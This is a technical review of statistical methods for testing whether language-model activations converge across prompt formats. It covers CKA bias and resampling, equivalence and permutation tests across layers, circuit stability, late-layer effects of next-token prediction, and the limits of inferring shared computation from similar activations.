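$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_{(i)}-\bar s\right)^2}.$$

The jackknife can also reduce bias, by replacing the full score $s$ with $ns-(n-1)\bar s$. According to *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), this reduces the bias from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$ if the $1/n$ term dominates and the leave-one-out scores don't vary too much. Ordinary CKA often fails the first condition. For unrelated activations with 20 independent coordinates and 200 problems, the jackknife would lower the expected score from 0.091 to 0.008, but with 4,096 coordinates only from 0.953 to 0.909. It therefore seems better to start from debiased CKA and use the jackknife only for the standard error.

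No method can remove the bias of CKA completely. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. They study a related distance that does have one,

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\langle \bar k,\bar k\rangle+\langle \bar h,\bar h\rangle-2\langle \bar k,\bar h\rangle,$$

where $\bar k$ and $\bar h$ are the centred similarities between inputs in the two representations, and the brackets average their products over pairs of inputs. Unlike CKA, the distance has no normalization, so it also depends on how large the activations are.

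Xiong and colleagues recommend bootstrapping inputs and neurons together to estimate uncertainty in the distance between representations. They warn that the bootstrap is unreliable when the distance is at or near zero, and suggest other methods in that case, such as a permutation test. This limitation is a problem for studies of convergence, because complete convergence would produce a distance near zero.

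### Testing the difference from the controls

An interval around the difference between the same-problem score and the control-pair scores tests the main question, which is whether the same-problem score is higher. An interval around the same-problem score alone isn't enough, and two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. Some problems will score high in every comparison, for example because their numbers are common in training text, and subtracting the scores problem by problem cancels this variation. If the two scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, this pairing makes the interval around the difference less than half as wide.

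Each block has a pair of problems that use the same numbers, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. For each problem, researchers can take the score of its digit version with its own Spanish version and subtract the score of its digit version with the other problem's Spanish version. They then average the two differences to get one value per block. With an average difference of 0.05 (0.93 against 0.88) and a standard deviation of 0.04 across the 50 blocks, the standard error is 0.0057 and the 95% confidence interval is 0.039 to 0.061.

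A more demanding threshold adds the separate effects of shared numbers and a shared answer, which gave 0.94 in the invented scores. The quantity to test in each block is then

$$s_{\text{same problem}}-s_{\text{same numbers}}-s_{\text{same answer}}+s_{\text{unrelated}}.$$

Its average is −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across blocks and an interval from −0.027 to 0.007, which includes zero. The same problem scores clearly higher than the same-numbers control, but there is no evidence that the formats share anything beyond the numbers and the answer.

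### Showing that two scores are equivalent

When a test finds no significant difference, the true difference may be zero, or the sample may be too small to detect it. Claims of convergence are often claims that a difference is absent, so the distinction matters. For example, researchers might want to show that translating a problem from digits into Spanish changes the activations no more than rewording it in digits does. Suppose the average similarity score is 0.012 lower for the translation, with a standard error of 0.008. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.004 to 0.028, includes zero, but it also includes differences that may be too large to ignore.

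An equivalence test requires researchers to choose a margin $\delta$, the largest difference they would regard as negligible, before they see the results. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the difference $d$ is $-\delta$ or lower and one against the hypothesis that it is $\delta$ or higher:

$$z_1=\frac{d+\delta}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad z_2=\frac{\delta-d}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

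At the 5% level, both one-sided test statistics must exceed about 1.645, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. With a margin of $\delta = 0.02$, the statistics are 4.0 and 1.0. The second is too low, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

With four times as many blocks and the same average difference, the standard error would be 0.004 and the two test statistics would be 8.0 and 2.0, enough to establish equivalence. The 95% interval, 0.004 to 0.020, would also exclude zero. We would conclude that the translation changes the activations, but by less than the margin.

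The margin is the hardest part to justify. In a layer where unrelated prompts have a cosine of 0.99, a margin of 0.02 would make them equivalent to identical prompts. Researchers should set the margin relative to the distance between unrelated and identical activations in the same layer. They could also set it to the distance that a change of spacing moves the activations in a separate set of problems. With either choice, a difference within the margin could still affect the model's answer.

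### Searching across 32 layers

If researchers test each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the 5% level, they have an 81% chance of at least one false positive when no layer has a real effect and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving $0.05/32 \approx 0.0016$. A permutation test needs at least 639 shuffles to produce a p-value that low, so no layer could pass with 200 shuffles.

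Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary here. Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and the 32 tests are far from independent. The maximum-statistic test takes this into account. Researchers record the highest score across layers,

$$T_{\text{obs}}=\max_{\ell} S(X_\ell,Y_\ell),$$

and then shuffle the problems in one format, using the same shuffle $\pi_r$ at every layer. They select the highest score again after each shuffle:

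$$T^{(r)}=\max_{\ell} S\big(X_\ell,\pi_r(Y_\ell)\big).$$

They then compute the p-value as in the basic permutation test, with the maxima in place of single scores. Because they repeat the search in every shuffle, it raises the shuffled scores as much as the observed one. Applying the same shuffle to all layers preserves the correlation between them. Any individual layer whose score exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima is also significant after allowing for the search.

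*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure, which Gröger and colleagues introduced, to compare vision models with language models. It took the maximum over every pair of layers, since the models have different layers. More capable models still agreed more on which items were neighbours, and on which links joined all the items into one tree with the shortest total length. But the trend flattened as the measure required closer agreement on the distances themselves, so how much of the trend survived the test depended on the measure.

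A measure with a different chance level at each layer can weaken the test. With ordinary CKA, most of the shuffled maxima would come from the layer with the most effective dimensions, which could hide a real effect in another layer. Researchers can avoid this by using debiased CKA, or by subtracting the mean of each layer's shuffled scores and dividing by their standard deviation before taking the maximum. If they also searched over token positions, components or similarity measures, the maximum has to include those too.

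To test the paired difference from a control, researchers can randomly flip the sign of each block's difference instead of shuffling problems, using the same flips at every layer. Neither test corrects the score at the highest-scoring layer, which tends to be too high because researchers chose that layer for its high score. They can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on half the blocks and estimating its score on the other half.

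### How much discovered circuits vary

Claims about shared circuits also need confidence intervals and tests. Researchers usually find a circuit by estimating how much each connection between components affects the output, averaging over many prompts, and keeping the connections with the largest effects. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a circuit found this way is an estimate from a sample. When they measured the effects in GPT-2 small exactly, by intervening on each connection, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. A connection near the cut-off can therefore easily enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

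They repeated the search on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three simple language tasks. They compared the circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The circuit error in the table is the share of inputs for which the circuit and the full model gave different outputs.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard overlap | Average circuit error |
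|---|---|---|
| 100 bootstrap resamples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 100 connections each with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72 connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap averages at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and the average here is well below that. The circuits also depended on the method's settings. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the reference circuit for its task.

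Bootstrapping changed the circuits more than new datasets did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts than to sampling noise. But new datasets also bring sampling noise, so one would expect them to change the circuits at least as much. Some other difference between the procedures, such as dataset size, may explain the gap.

Better estimation can reduce part of the variation. The usual gradient method moves the input in small steps from a contrasting prompt to the original one and weights the gradients at each step equally. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. They compared circuits from four subsamples of 1,000 prompts, drawn without replacement from about 10,000. Overall, circuits from different subsamples overlapped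 at least as much with the new method as with the old one.

Variation between templates, by contrast, may reflect real differences in how the model processes them. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task, which tests whether the model matches a verb to a singular or plural noun. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks they examined, and they conclude that a circuit covering every wording of a task may be unattainable.

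The near-zero overlap can be consistent with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrases, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb task and built each circuit from an average over many prompts. An average over a mixture of wordings can be stable even if the model uses a different circuit for each wording. The near-zero overlap comes from one task on a small, old model, so it doesn't establish how larger models behave, but it does show why five templates are a weak basis for claims about a whole format.

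Circuit comparisons also need control pairs. Wu and colleagues also tested whether making a model sparse, so that most of its weights are zero, leads it to use one circuit for all templates. The overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but the overlap between different tasks rose to a similar level, so they found no strong evidence that the model had merged its template circuits.

In the running example, the natural upper benchmark is the overlap between two circuits found on separate halves of the digit problems. A digit-Spanish overlap of 0.50 would be close to the most we could expect from identical circuits if that benchmark were 0.56, but would indicate a substantial difference if it were 0.95. Both comparisons have to use the same number of problems per circuit, because smaller samples give noisier circuits.

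### What a report should state

- The unit of resampling, the number of units, and whether the interval describes new problems, new wordings or both.
- The paired difference between the same-problem score and each control, with its interval.
- How the resampling dealt with duplicated problems.
- For a claim of equivalence, the margin, the reason for it, and when the researchers set it.
- Every layer, position, component and measure they tried, the number of shuffles, and whether they repeated the selection inside each shuffle.
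- For circuits, the overlap between repeated searches within one format, and the settings of the search.

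## Convergence by depth and the special case of late layers

Showing that prompt variants converge from layer to layer requires measuring their similarity across the model's depth. Studies that do this mostly find that similarity rises towards the middle layers. In the last layers, similarity falls in some experiments and is high in others. High similarity there is also the weakest evidence of a shared computation, because the model predicts its next token from the last layer, so prompts with the same predictions must end in similar states even if the model reached them differently.

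### Numerals, number words and translations in the middle layers

The claim that representations of numerals and number words converge in the middle layers goes back to *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* by Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024). They proposed that a model maps different kinds of input, such as languages, code, arithmetic and images, into one shared space in its intermediate layers, where inputs with the same meaning lie close together. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which one brain region integrates information from other regions, such as those for sight and hearing.

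For arithmetic, the researchers used cosine similarity to compare expressions such as "5+3" with English ones such as "five plus three". Of the pairs, 1,123 were exact translations, 13,293 had the same value but were not translations (such as "5+3" and "two plus six"), and about 1.25 million had different values. Exact translations scored high, as expected, because a model's starting vectors for "5" and "five" are already close. Same-value pairs also scored higher than pairs with different values. When they subtracted the average over non-translations, the advantage of exact translations was large in the early and middle layers and fell to almost nothing by the end. The plots include 95% confidence intervals.

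The same-value pairs resemble the same-answer control, but their first numbers are also close together. The second number in these expressions only runs from 1 to 9, so two sums with the same value have first numbers at most 8 apart, while the first numbers of two randomly chosen sums are about 30 apart on average. A model that recorded only the rough size of the first number would therefore represent same-value sums more similarly than random ones, even if it never computed the sums. The pair 44 + 22 and 91 − 25 avoids this problem, since its first numbers are 47 apart.

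Similarity between the representations may fall in the last layers because the prompts lead to different next tokens. The expressions stop before the equals sign, so "5+3" is likely to continue with a symbol and "five plus three" with a word such as "equals". This would make the final states differ even if the model had represented both expressions in the same way in earlier layers.

Wu and colleagues found a similar curve for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the last token, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. They also compared sentences with a logical notation of their meaning, using a stricter control. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the control swapped the two names in the notation, which kept the words but changed who sold the cake to whom, just as 44 − 22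 keeps the numbers in 44 + 22 but changes the operation. Matching pairs still scored higher than swapped pairs, except in BLOOM, the oldest kind of model they tested, which did little better than chance.

A model that represents a number similarly in different notations may still be unable to use those representations across notations. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that probes could read the size of numbers from models' activations, but the models did only slightly better than chance at comparing numbers written in different notations.

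In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) compared translated problems at the final position, which is closer to the running example's design. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct logic and mathematics problems in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. The cosine similarity between two translations of the same problem rose in the early layers, stayed level through the middle and fell at the end. For different problems in the same language, it fell and then rose. The curves are averages of 1,000 random draws and have no confidence intervals.

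The comparison doesn't include different problems in different languages, which would be the natural baseline for the translations. But the opposite trends are still evidence that the middle layers do more than add a large common direction to every activation, because that should have made both curves rise there.

Shao and colleagues interpret the curves as three stages: layers that turn language into concepts, layers that reason, and layers that turn concepts back into text. They tested the importance of each stage by storing the weights of one block of layers at 4-bit precision. On the logic dataset LogicalDeduction, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 43.2% when they did this to the main reasoning block and 47.5 to 48.9% when they did it to another block. However, the reasoning block contained 20 of the model's 32 layers and the first stage only two, so one would expect a larger loss from its size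 alone. The similarity curves are better evidence for a change with depth than for what each stage does.

### Disagreement about the last layers

In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) rewrote programs in ways that change the tokens but not what the program does, such as renaming a variable from "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst" or adding optional spaces. They compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's representations of the last token of each altered stretch of code before and after the change. The cosine similarity was almost 0 at the input, rose and usually levelled off in the middle layers, and dropped at the last layer.

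For two of the spacing rules, similarity stayed low even in the middle layers. One of these rules adds a space inside an empty pair of brackets. Across the models, it was among the rules that most often turned a correct output into an incorrect one or the reverse, which suggests that the difference in activations mattered for the output. But Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these curves and no scores for unrelated pieces of code. Anisotropy changes with depth, so the cosine similarity between unrelated pieces might rise and fall similarly.

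Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow of Babel*, found high similarity in the final layers. They wrote 400 short causal chains such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", with a Chinese version of each, and also reversed the chains to run from the last effect back to the cause. They asked Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat to name the final result and compared its activations at the last token of the chain, before the question, using only pairs for which it answered both versions correctly.

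English and Chinese chains in the same order were the most similar across most layers. Chinese chains and their reversals were the least similar in the middle layers. The model was also least accurate on reversed Chinese chains, at about 77% compared with 91% for the ordinary order. In the final layers, every kind of pair reached a fairly high cosine similarity. Wang and colleagues infer that once the model reasons successfully, it forms functionally equivalent representations of the causes and effects.

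The curves alone don't support that inference. Without pairs that have wrong answers for comparison, we can't tell whether success had anything to do with the convergence. The curves also lack confidence intervals and a comparison with unrelated chains. The chains in the printed examples all end in a full stop, after which many texts can continue in similar ways, so unrelated chains might look just as similar at that point.

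The next token the model predicts could explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Similarity falls between translations of a problem, whose answers tend to be in different languages, and rises between different problems in one language, whose answers may well start with the same words. Shao and colleagues attribute this rise to the shared language, but a shared first word would be enough to produce it.

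### Identical predictions require identical final states

The connection between predictions and final states is partly a matter of algebra. Let $n$ be the final state, meaning the residual stream at the final position after the last layer and the model's final normalization. Each token $y$ has a fixed unembedding vector $g(y)$. As *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) sets out, the probability of $y$ as the next token is

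$$p(y)=\frac{\exp(n\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(n\cdot g(y'))}.$$

The unembedding vectors are the rows of a matrix $W$, one per token, so the scores of all tokens are $Wn$. In Llama-3.1-8B, $W$ has about 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns. We assume that $W$ has full column rank, which means that only the zero vector gives every token a score of zero. We also assume that the constant vector $\mathbf 1$ is not in the span of the columns of $W$, which means that no final state can give every token the same nonzero score.

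Suppose that prompts $a$ and $b$ give every token exactly the same probability. The exponential formula turns two lists of scores into the same probabilities only if the lists differ by one constant $c$, so

$$W(n_a-n_b)=c\,\mathbf 1.$$

If $c$ were not zero, we could divide by it and write $\mathbf 1$ as a combination of the columns of $W$, which the second assumption rules out. So $c=0$ and

$$W(n_a-n_b)=0.$$

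Full column rank then gives $n_a=n_b$.

This derivation doesn't involve the earlier layers. The final states would be identical even if the model recalled 66 for one prompt and calculated it for the other, as long as its next-token probabilities were the same for both prompts.

Researchers can check both assumptions at once by subtracting each column's average from $W$ and confirming that the smallest singular value of the result is above zero. A value of zero is very unlikely because $W$ has so many more rows than columns. In Llama models, as long as none of the final normalization's learned weights is zero, identical normalized states also mean that the raw residual streams point in the same direction, with a cosine of 1, though their lengths may differ.

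This result is stronger than the corresponding one for separate models. *All or None* (2024) reviews earlier proofs that two models with equal next-token distributions have the same representations up to an invertible linear map, if those representations are diverse enough. Two prompts in one model share the same $W$, which removes this ambiguity.

The algebra applies only to the final state, but it indirectly constrains the states just before it because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Shao and colleagues found cosines above 0.95, or angles below about 18 degrees, between neighbouring layers in the later part of the network. If two prompts had identical final states and the last layer turned each vector by 18 degrees, their states one layer earlier could be at most 36 degrees apart, a cosine of at least 0.80. Two layers earlier the minimum cosine would be 0.30, and three layers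 earlier it would be negative. In practice, neighbouring layers differ more at the very end, so the minimums are even lower.

### Agreement on the answer forces much less

Two variants hardly ever have identical probabilities for all 128,000 tokens. Usually researchers know only that the model gave the same answer, which means that one token scored highest for both prompts. An invented vocabulary of three tokens shows how little this implies:

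| Token | Unembedding vector | Score with state (3, 2.9) | Score with state (3, −2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | (2, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| 65 | (0, 2) | 5.8 | −5.8 |
| the | (−1, −1) | −5.9 | −0.1 |

The matrix in this example satisfies both assumptions. The model answers 66 in both states, with a probability of 55% in one and 99.8% in the other, but the cosine similarity between the states is only 0.03. Two prompts with the same top token therefore don't mathematically have to produce similar states, so if their similarity is 0.9, researchers have to find out why.

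Two states can differ even when they produce nearly identical distributions. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million after one prompt and one in a billion after the other. The token adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence between the two distributions, but its score relative to the leading token differs by about 6.9, so the states must differ. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives an example of separate models with a small KL divergence between their distributions but representations related by a non-linear transformation.

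When variants call for different tokens, the same formula forces their final states apart. Suppose the digit prompt gives "66" a probability of 0.9 and "sixty" 0.001, and the English prompt gives the reverse. Then

$$(n_a-n_b)\cdot\big(g(\text{66})-g(\text{sixty})\big)=2\ln 900\approx 13.6.$$

The states must differ along that direction even if the model did the same addition, so a fall in similarity at the end of the network is no evidence against a shared computation.

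Centring each format removes the average difference between writing numerals and writing words, but other differences in output can still affect the comparison. If the tokenizer keeps "sixty" whole, the first token of the English answer is the same for every result from 60 to 69. The last layer has to distinguish 66 from 62 in the digit format, but in English the model doesn't have to do so until the next token. Representations in the last layers may therefore differ between the two formats because the English ones group problems by tens. Researchers can avoid this by asking for digit answers in every format, or by comparing the formats only at earlier layers.

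*LinguaMap* (2026) compares translated prompts by averaging each prompt's activations over its tokens. In the last layers, at most of those tokens, the model is predicting the next word of the prompt. The averages for English and Spanish should therefore separate in these layers even if the answer to both prompts is the same numeral.

### What the late layers do

The algebra can't explain similarity several layers before the output, but experiments show that predictions organize the representations in much more of the network than the last layer. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is". There are 144 such prompts, 12 for each answer.

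They shifted the activation at the starting month towards the average for another month, for example from May to June. Separately, they shifted the activation at the final position towards the average for prompts with another predicted month. The first change had its main effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the second worked mainly in the last third.

This pattern partly reflects when the model moves information. Once attention heads have copied the starting month to the final position, changing it at its original position has little effect. The experiment shows that the last third of the layers is where a vector built from predictions can change the prediction, but not that the model has finished the calculation by then.

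Haim and McNamee also used 1,000 Wikipedia passages to test whether similar activations go with similar predictions. At the fourth token from the end of each passage, they compared the angles between activations with the differences between the models' next-token distributions. The two were uncorrelated in early layers, but in the late phase, passages with a smaller angle between them also had more similar predictions. Ordinary distance between activations had no stable relationship to the difference in predictions. In the months task, changing only the direction of the activation at the final position worked in the late layers, but changing only its length did not work in any layer. The direction of a late activation, which cosine similarity compares, therefore reflects the output to a considerable extent.

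*Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen et al., 2026) divides the model's work by token position instead of depth. "Processing" happens where the model reads the text it has to judge, and "production" where it generates its answer. The tasks were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers put the instruction before or after the text, or replaced it with four solved examples, and trained probes to predict the correct judgement from the activations.

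Changing the prompt had little effect on probe accuracy at the text's tokens, shifting it by up to 0.7 percentage points in either direction, but shifted it by up to 2.2 points at the output tokens. Probe accuracy also tracked how well the models answered when measured at the output tokens (a rank correlation of 0.62), but not at the text's tokens (−0.15).

They then blocked attention from the instruction to all later tokens, which cut the models' scores by 58 points. When they blocked attention only from the instruction to the text, scores fell by 4 points. The broader block took scores from about 66% to around 8%, far below the 50% that guessing "yes" or "no" would give. Most of the failures must therefore have been something other than wrong "yes" or "no" answers, most likely because the models could no longer access the instruction to answer in that form. Still, the small effect of the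 narrower block supports the claim that instructions do little to change how the models process the text.

For variants of an arithmetic problem, this suggests recording activations at the last token of each number as well as at the final position. If activations match across formats at the numbers but not at the final position, the formats may differ mainly in how the model produces the answer. However, Waldis and colleagues kept the text itself the same across prompts, so the stability they found at its tokens may not extend to changing "44" to "cuarenta y cuatro".

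### Checks for convergence that comes only from the answer

Researchers can use two different problems with the same answer to measure how much convergence the answer produces by itself. For example, they can write 44 + 22 in digits and 91 − 25 in Spanish, ask for a numeral in both prompts, and measure the similarity of the representations at each layer. They can then compare the result with the similarity between 44 + 22 in digits and 44 + 22 in Spanish. If similarity rises equally for both pairs, the rise gives no reason to think that the formats share more than the answer.

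They can also take the answer's output direction out of the activations. With $\bar g$ as the average unembedding vector, the direction and the corrected final state are

$$u=\frac{g(\text{66})-\bar g}{\lVert g(\text{66})-\bar g\rVert},\qquad n'=n-(n\cdot u)\,u.$$

After this step, the score for "66" equals the average score over all tokens, so $n'$ does not promote "66". To use the same method at an earlier layer, researchers first apply the final normalization to that layer's activation.

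Removing one direction may not be enough, because a model that favours "66" will probably also give fairly high scores to "65" and "67". Researchers could remove the output directions of all possible answers (at most 70 in the running example). But 44 and 22 are among those answers, so this could also delete information about the numbers in the problem. Removing the directions of 70 unrelated tokens would show how much of the drop in similarity comes just from removing 70 directions. The check can also miss the answer if earlier layers represent it in directions that the unembedding doesn't use.

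Comparing representations at layers before the answer is decodable avoids some of these difficulties. Naganna and colleagues' probes first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 of Llama-3-8B, so similarity at layer 12, for example, is less likely to come from the answer. It could easily come from the operands, though, so comparing 44 + 22 with 44 − 22 matters more there. The answer may also be present even when a probe can't decode it, so it is safer to include the same-answer pair at every layer.

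The fourth check is the logit lens, a method that Wu and colleagues credit to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there:

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(W n_\ell),$$

where $n_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, usually after the final normalization. Researchers can then see at which layer "66" becomes a leading candidate, and which tokens come before it.

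The lens can show an answer in a form that the model doesn't output. Wu and colleagues found that when Llama-3 read Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. For equations with a missing last number, such as "8=5+", the numeral and the English number word had similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the numeral dominated. If the probabilities of "66" and "sixty" rose together for both the digit prompt and the English prompt before the formats separated, that would suggest a shared answer despite the different outputs.

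They also tested whether such directions affect the output. They built a vector from English number words to turn "three" into "two", and added it at the last plus sign in equations like "4=1+3". With a strong enough vector, the models wrote "4=1+2+1" or the equivalent in over 90% of cases. This shows that English and numeral prompts share a usable representation of the number the model is about to write. It is weaker evidence of shared arithmetic, because they intervened at layer 25 or 30, close to the output. The added "+1" doesn't strengthen that evidence, since a model that has just written "4=1+2" can work out the rest from the text.

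The lens can miss an answer in the early layers, because an intermediate activation can contain it in a form that $W$ doesn't read. In those layers, neither the Chinese nor the English word was more probable than chance. It is also better to compare more than the top token. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models could stop computing before the last layer, compares each layer with the final one by the cosine between activations, the similarity of the token scores and the overlap between the sets of leading tokens. Researchers could use the same three measures to compare two prompts at one layer.

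The table lists the expected result of each check, assuming that the activations are centred and that both prompts call for "66" in digits.

| Check | 44 + 22 in digits and 91 − 25 in Spanish, if they share only the answer | 44 + 22 in both formats, if they share more than the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same-answer control | close to unrelated problems at first, then a rise as the answer forms | higher than the same-answer pair at the same layer |
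| Removing the answer's output direction | most of the late rise disappears | a clear advantage over unrelated problems remains |
| Layers before the answer is decodable | no more alike than unrelated problems | more alike than unrelated problems |
| Logit lens | "66" emerges in both, but earlier candidates overlap no more than for unrelated problems | earlier candidates overlap more than for the same-answer pair |

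As with the shuffling tests, shared numbers, operation and answer would be enough to meet every condition in the last column. To find out whether the model also uses them in the same way, researchers need to change the activations and observe the output.

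## What similar activations do and do not imply about computation

Similar activations don't prove that the model reaches the answer in the same way, because different computations might produce them. The same computation might also produce different activations in each prompt format, so a difference in activations doesn't prove a difference in computation.

Most research on this compares separate networks and covers their function, meaning which output each gives for each input, rather than the steps in between. In their survey of similarity measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues draw one fairly firm conclusion, that two networks with different outputs must have different activations at some layer unless the final layer alone explains the difference. Networks can still produce similar outputs from dissimilar activations. A high similarity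 score also doesn't guarantee similar outputs, because the measure may ignore a difference that affects them.

### Small networks that add

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out both failures exactly for networks with two linear layers,

$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x,$$

where $h = W_1x$ are the hidden activations. For any invertible matrix $Q$, we can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The two changes cancel, so the output stays the same, but the hidden activations become $Qh$.

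Four invented networks that each receive two numbers, $a$ and $b$, illustrate what this allows. The CKA scores hold when $a$ and $b$ vary independently and by the same amount.

| Network | Hidden activations | Output | Output for 44 and 22 | CKA with network 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(a,\ b)$ | $h_1+h_2$ | 66 | 1 |
| 2 | $(a,\ b)$ | $h_1-h_2$ | 22 | 1 |
| 3 | $(10a,\ 0.1b)$ | $0.1h_1+10h_2$ | 66 | 0.71 |
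| 4 | $(a+b,\ a-b)$ | $h_1$ | 66 | 1 |

Networks 1 and 2 have identical activations, but network 1 adds and network 2 subtracts. Networks 1 and 3 always give the same answer, yet their CKA is only 0.71. Network 4 also gives the same answers as network 1, and their CKA is 1, but network 4 adds the numbers in its first layer while network 1 adds them in its second. So matching outputs and a CKA of 1 don't show which layer does the addition.

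A network's hidden activations can change greatly without changing its outputs. Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden activations for one task in the shape of an elephant while keeping the network's outputs the same. They also turned a nonlinear network's activations for 1,024 training images of handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants, and the network still assigned the same label to every training image. In simulations with linear networks, they found that how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on which type of solution each network used, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

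This makes it puzzling that trained networks often do have similar representations. Robustness to parameter noise, meaning small random changes to the weights, is one possible reason. With suitably scaled noise in each layer, the expected error on $P$ training inputs is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\right),$$

where $X$ contains the inputs and $c$ doesn't depend on the weights. The error is smallest when the activations and the output weights are both small. In the invented example, the part that depends on the weights is about 50 times as large for network 3 as for network 1. The most robust network of all would keep only $a+b$ in its hidden layer, since $a-b$ adds to the error without helping with the answer.

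Braun and colleagues prove that all networks that minimise this error for a given task have the same table of dot products between their activations for each pair of inputs. Their activations can therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection, which CKA ignores. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't guarantee a shared table, and neither does good performance on new data. Even for the most robust networks, though, similar activations don't show that two networks compute the same function, because a network that outputs $-(a+b)$ would have the same table as one that outputs $a+b$.

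### Simple features dominate the scores

Another problem is that when a network computes several things at once, similarity scores don't weigh them by importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output several independent properties of each input, each through a separate output. In the basic experiment, the input was 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The trained network computed both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer.

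Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap in variance between easy and hard properties but didn't close it. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the bias toward easy properties partly to the order of learning and partly to the larger number of ways to encode a hard property. Common properties also accounted for more variance than rare ones, and in transformers, so did properties that the model reported earlier in its output. There were exceptions, such as one type of image network in which shape accounted for more variance than colour, although the network learned colour faster.

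A property can account for a small share of the variance and still have a large effect on the output. When the researchers pushed the activations along the hard property's direction, the network changed only its answer about that property. Changing its answer about the easy property took a larger push. But RSA mostly reflected the easy properties. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even were less similar to each other under RSA than either was to a network that computed only easy properties.

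In arithmetic, the rough size of a sum is probably an easy property, while whether the units digits produce a carry depends on both digits jointly. Since high-variance directions dominate CKA, two prompt formats that represent rough size similarly could score close to 1 even if only one of them represents the carry. Two formats could also score low even if the model computes the sum the same way in both, because they differ in some prominent property unrelated to the sum.

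### When similar representations do guarantee similar function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This sounds like a contradiction of Braun and colleagues' result, but the two use "function" differently. For Almudévar and Ortega, representational similarity between $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, two representations of an input $X$, requires that

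$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0.$$

The first term is the information that $Z_2$ would add about the input for someone who already knew $Z_1$. If both terms are zero, the two representations contain exactly the same information about the input. They are functionally similar for a task with correct answer $Y$ if

$$I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0.$$

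When the input determines the answer, as 44, 22 and "plus" determine 66, the first condition implies the second. The converse is false because two representations can encode the same answer but discard different details of the input.

Functional similarity in this sense concerns what an ideal readout could extract from the activations, not what the network outputs with its own readout. Networks 1 and 2 count as functionally similar because a new readout could compute either the sum or the difference from each network's activations. "Similar" here means exactly equivalent, so the theorem doesn't apply to a score of 0.93.

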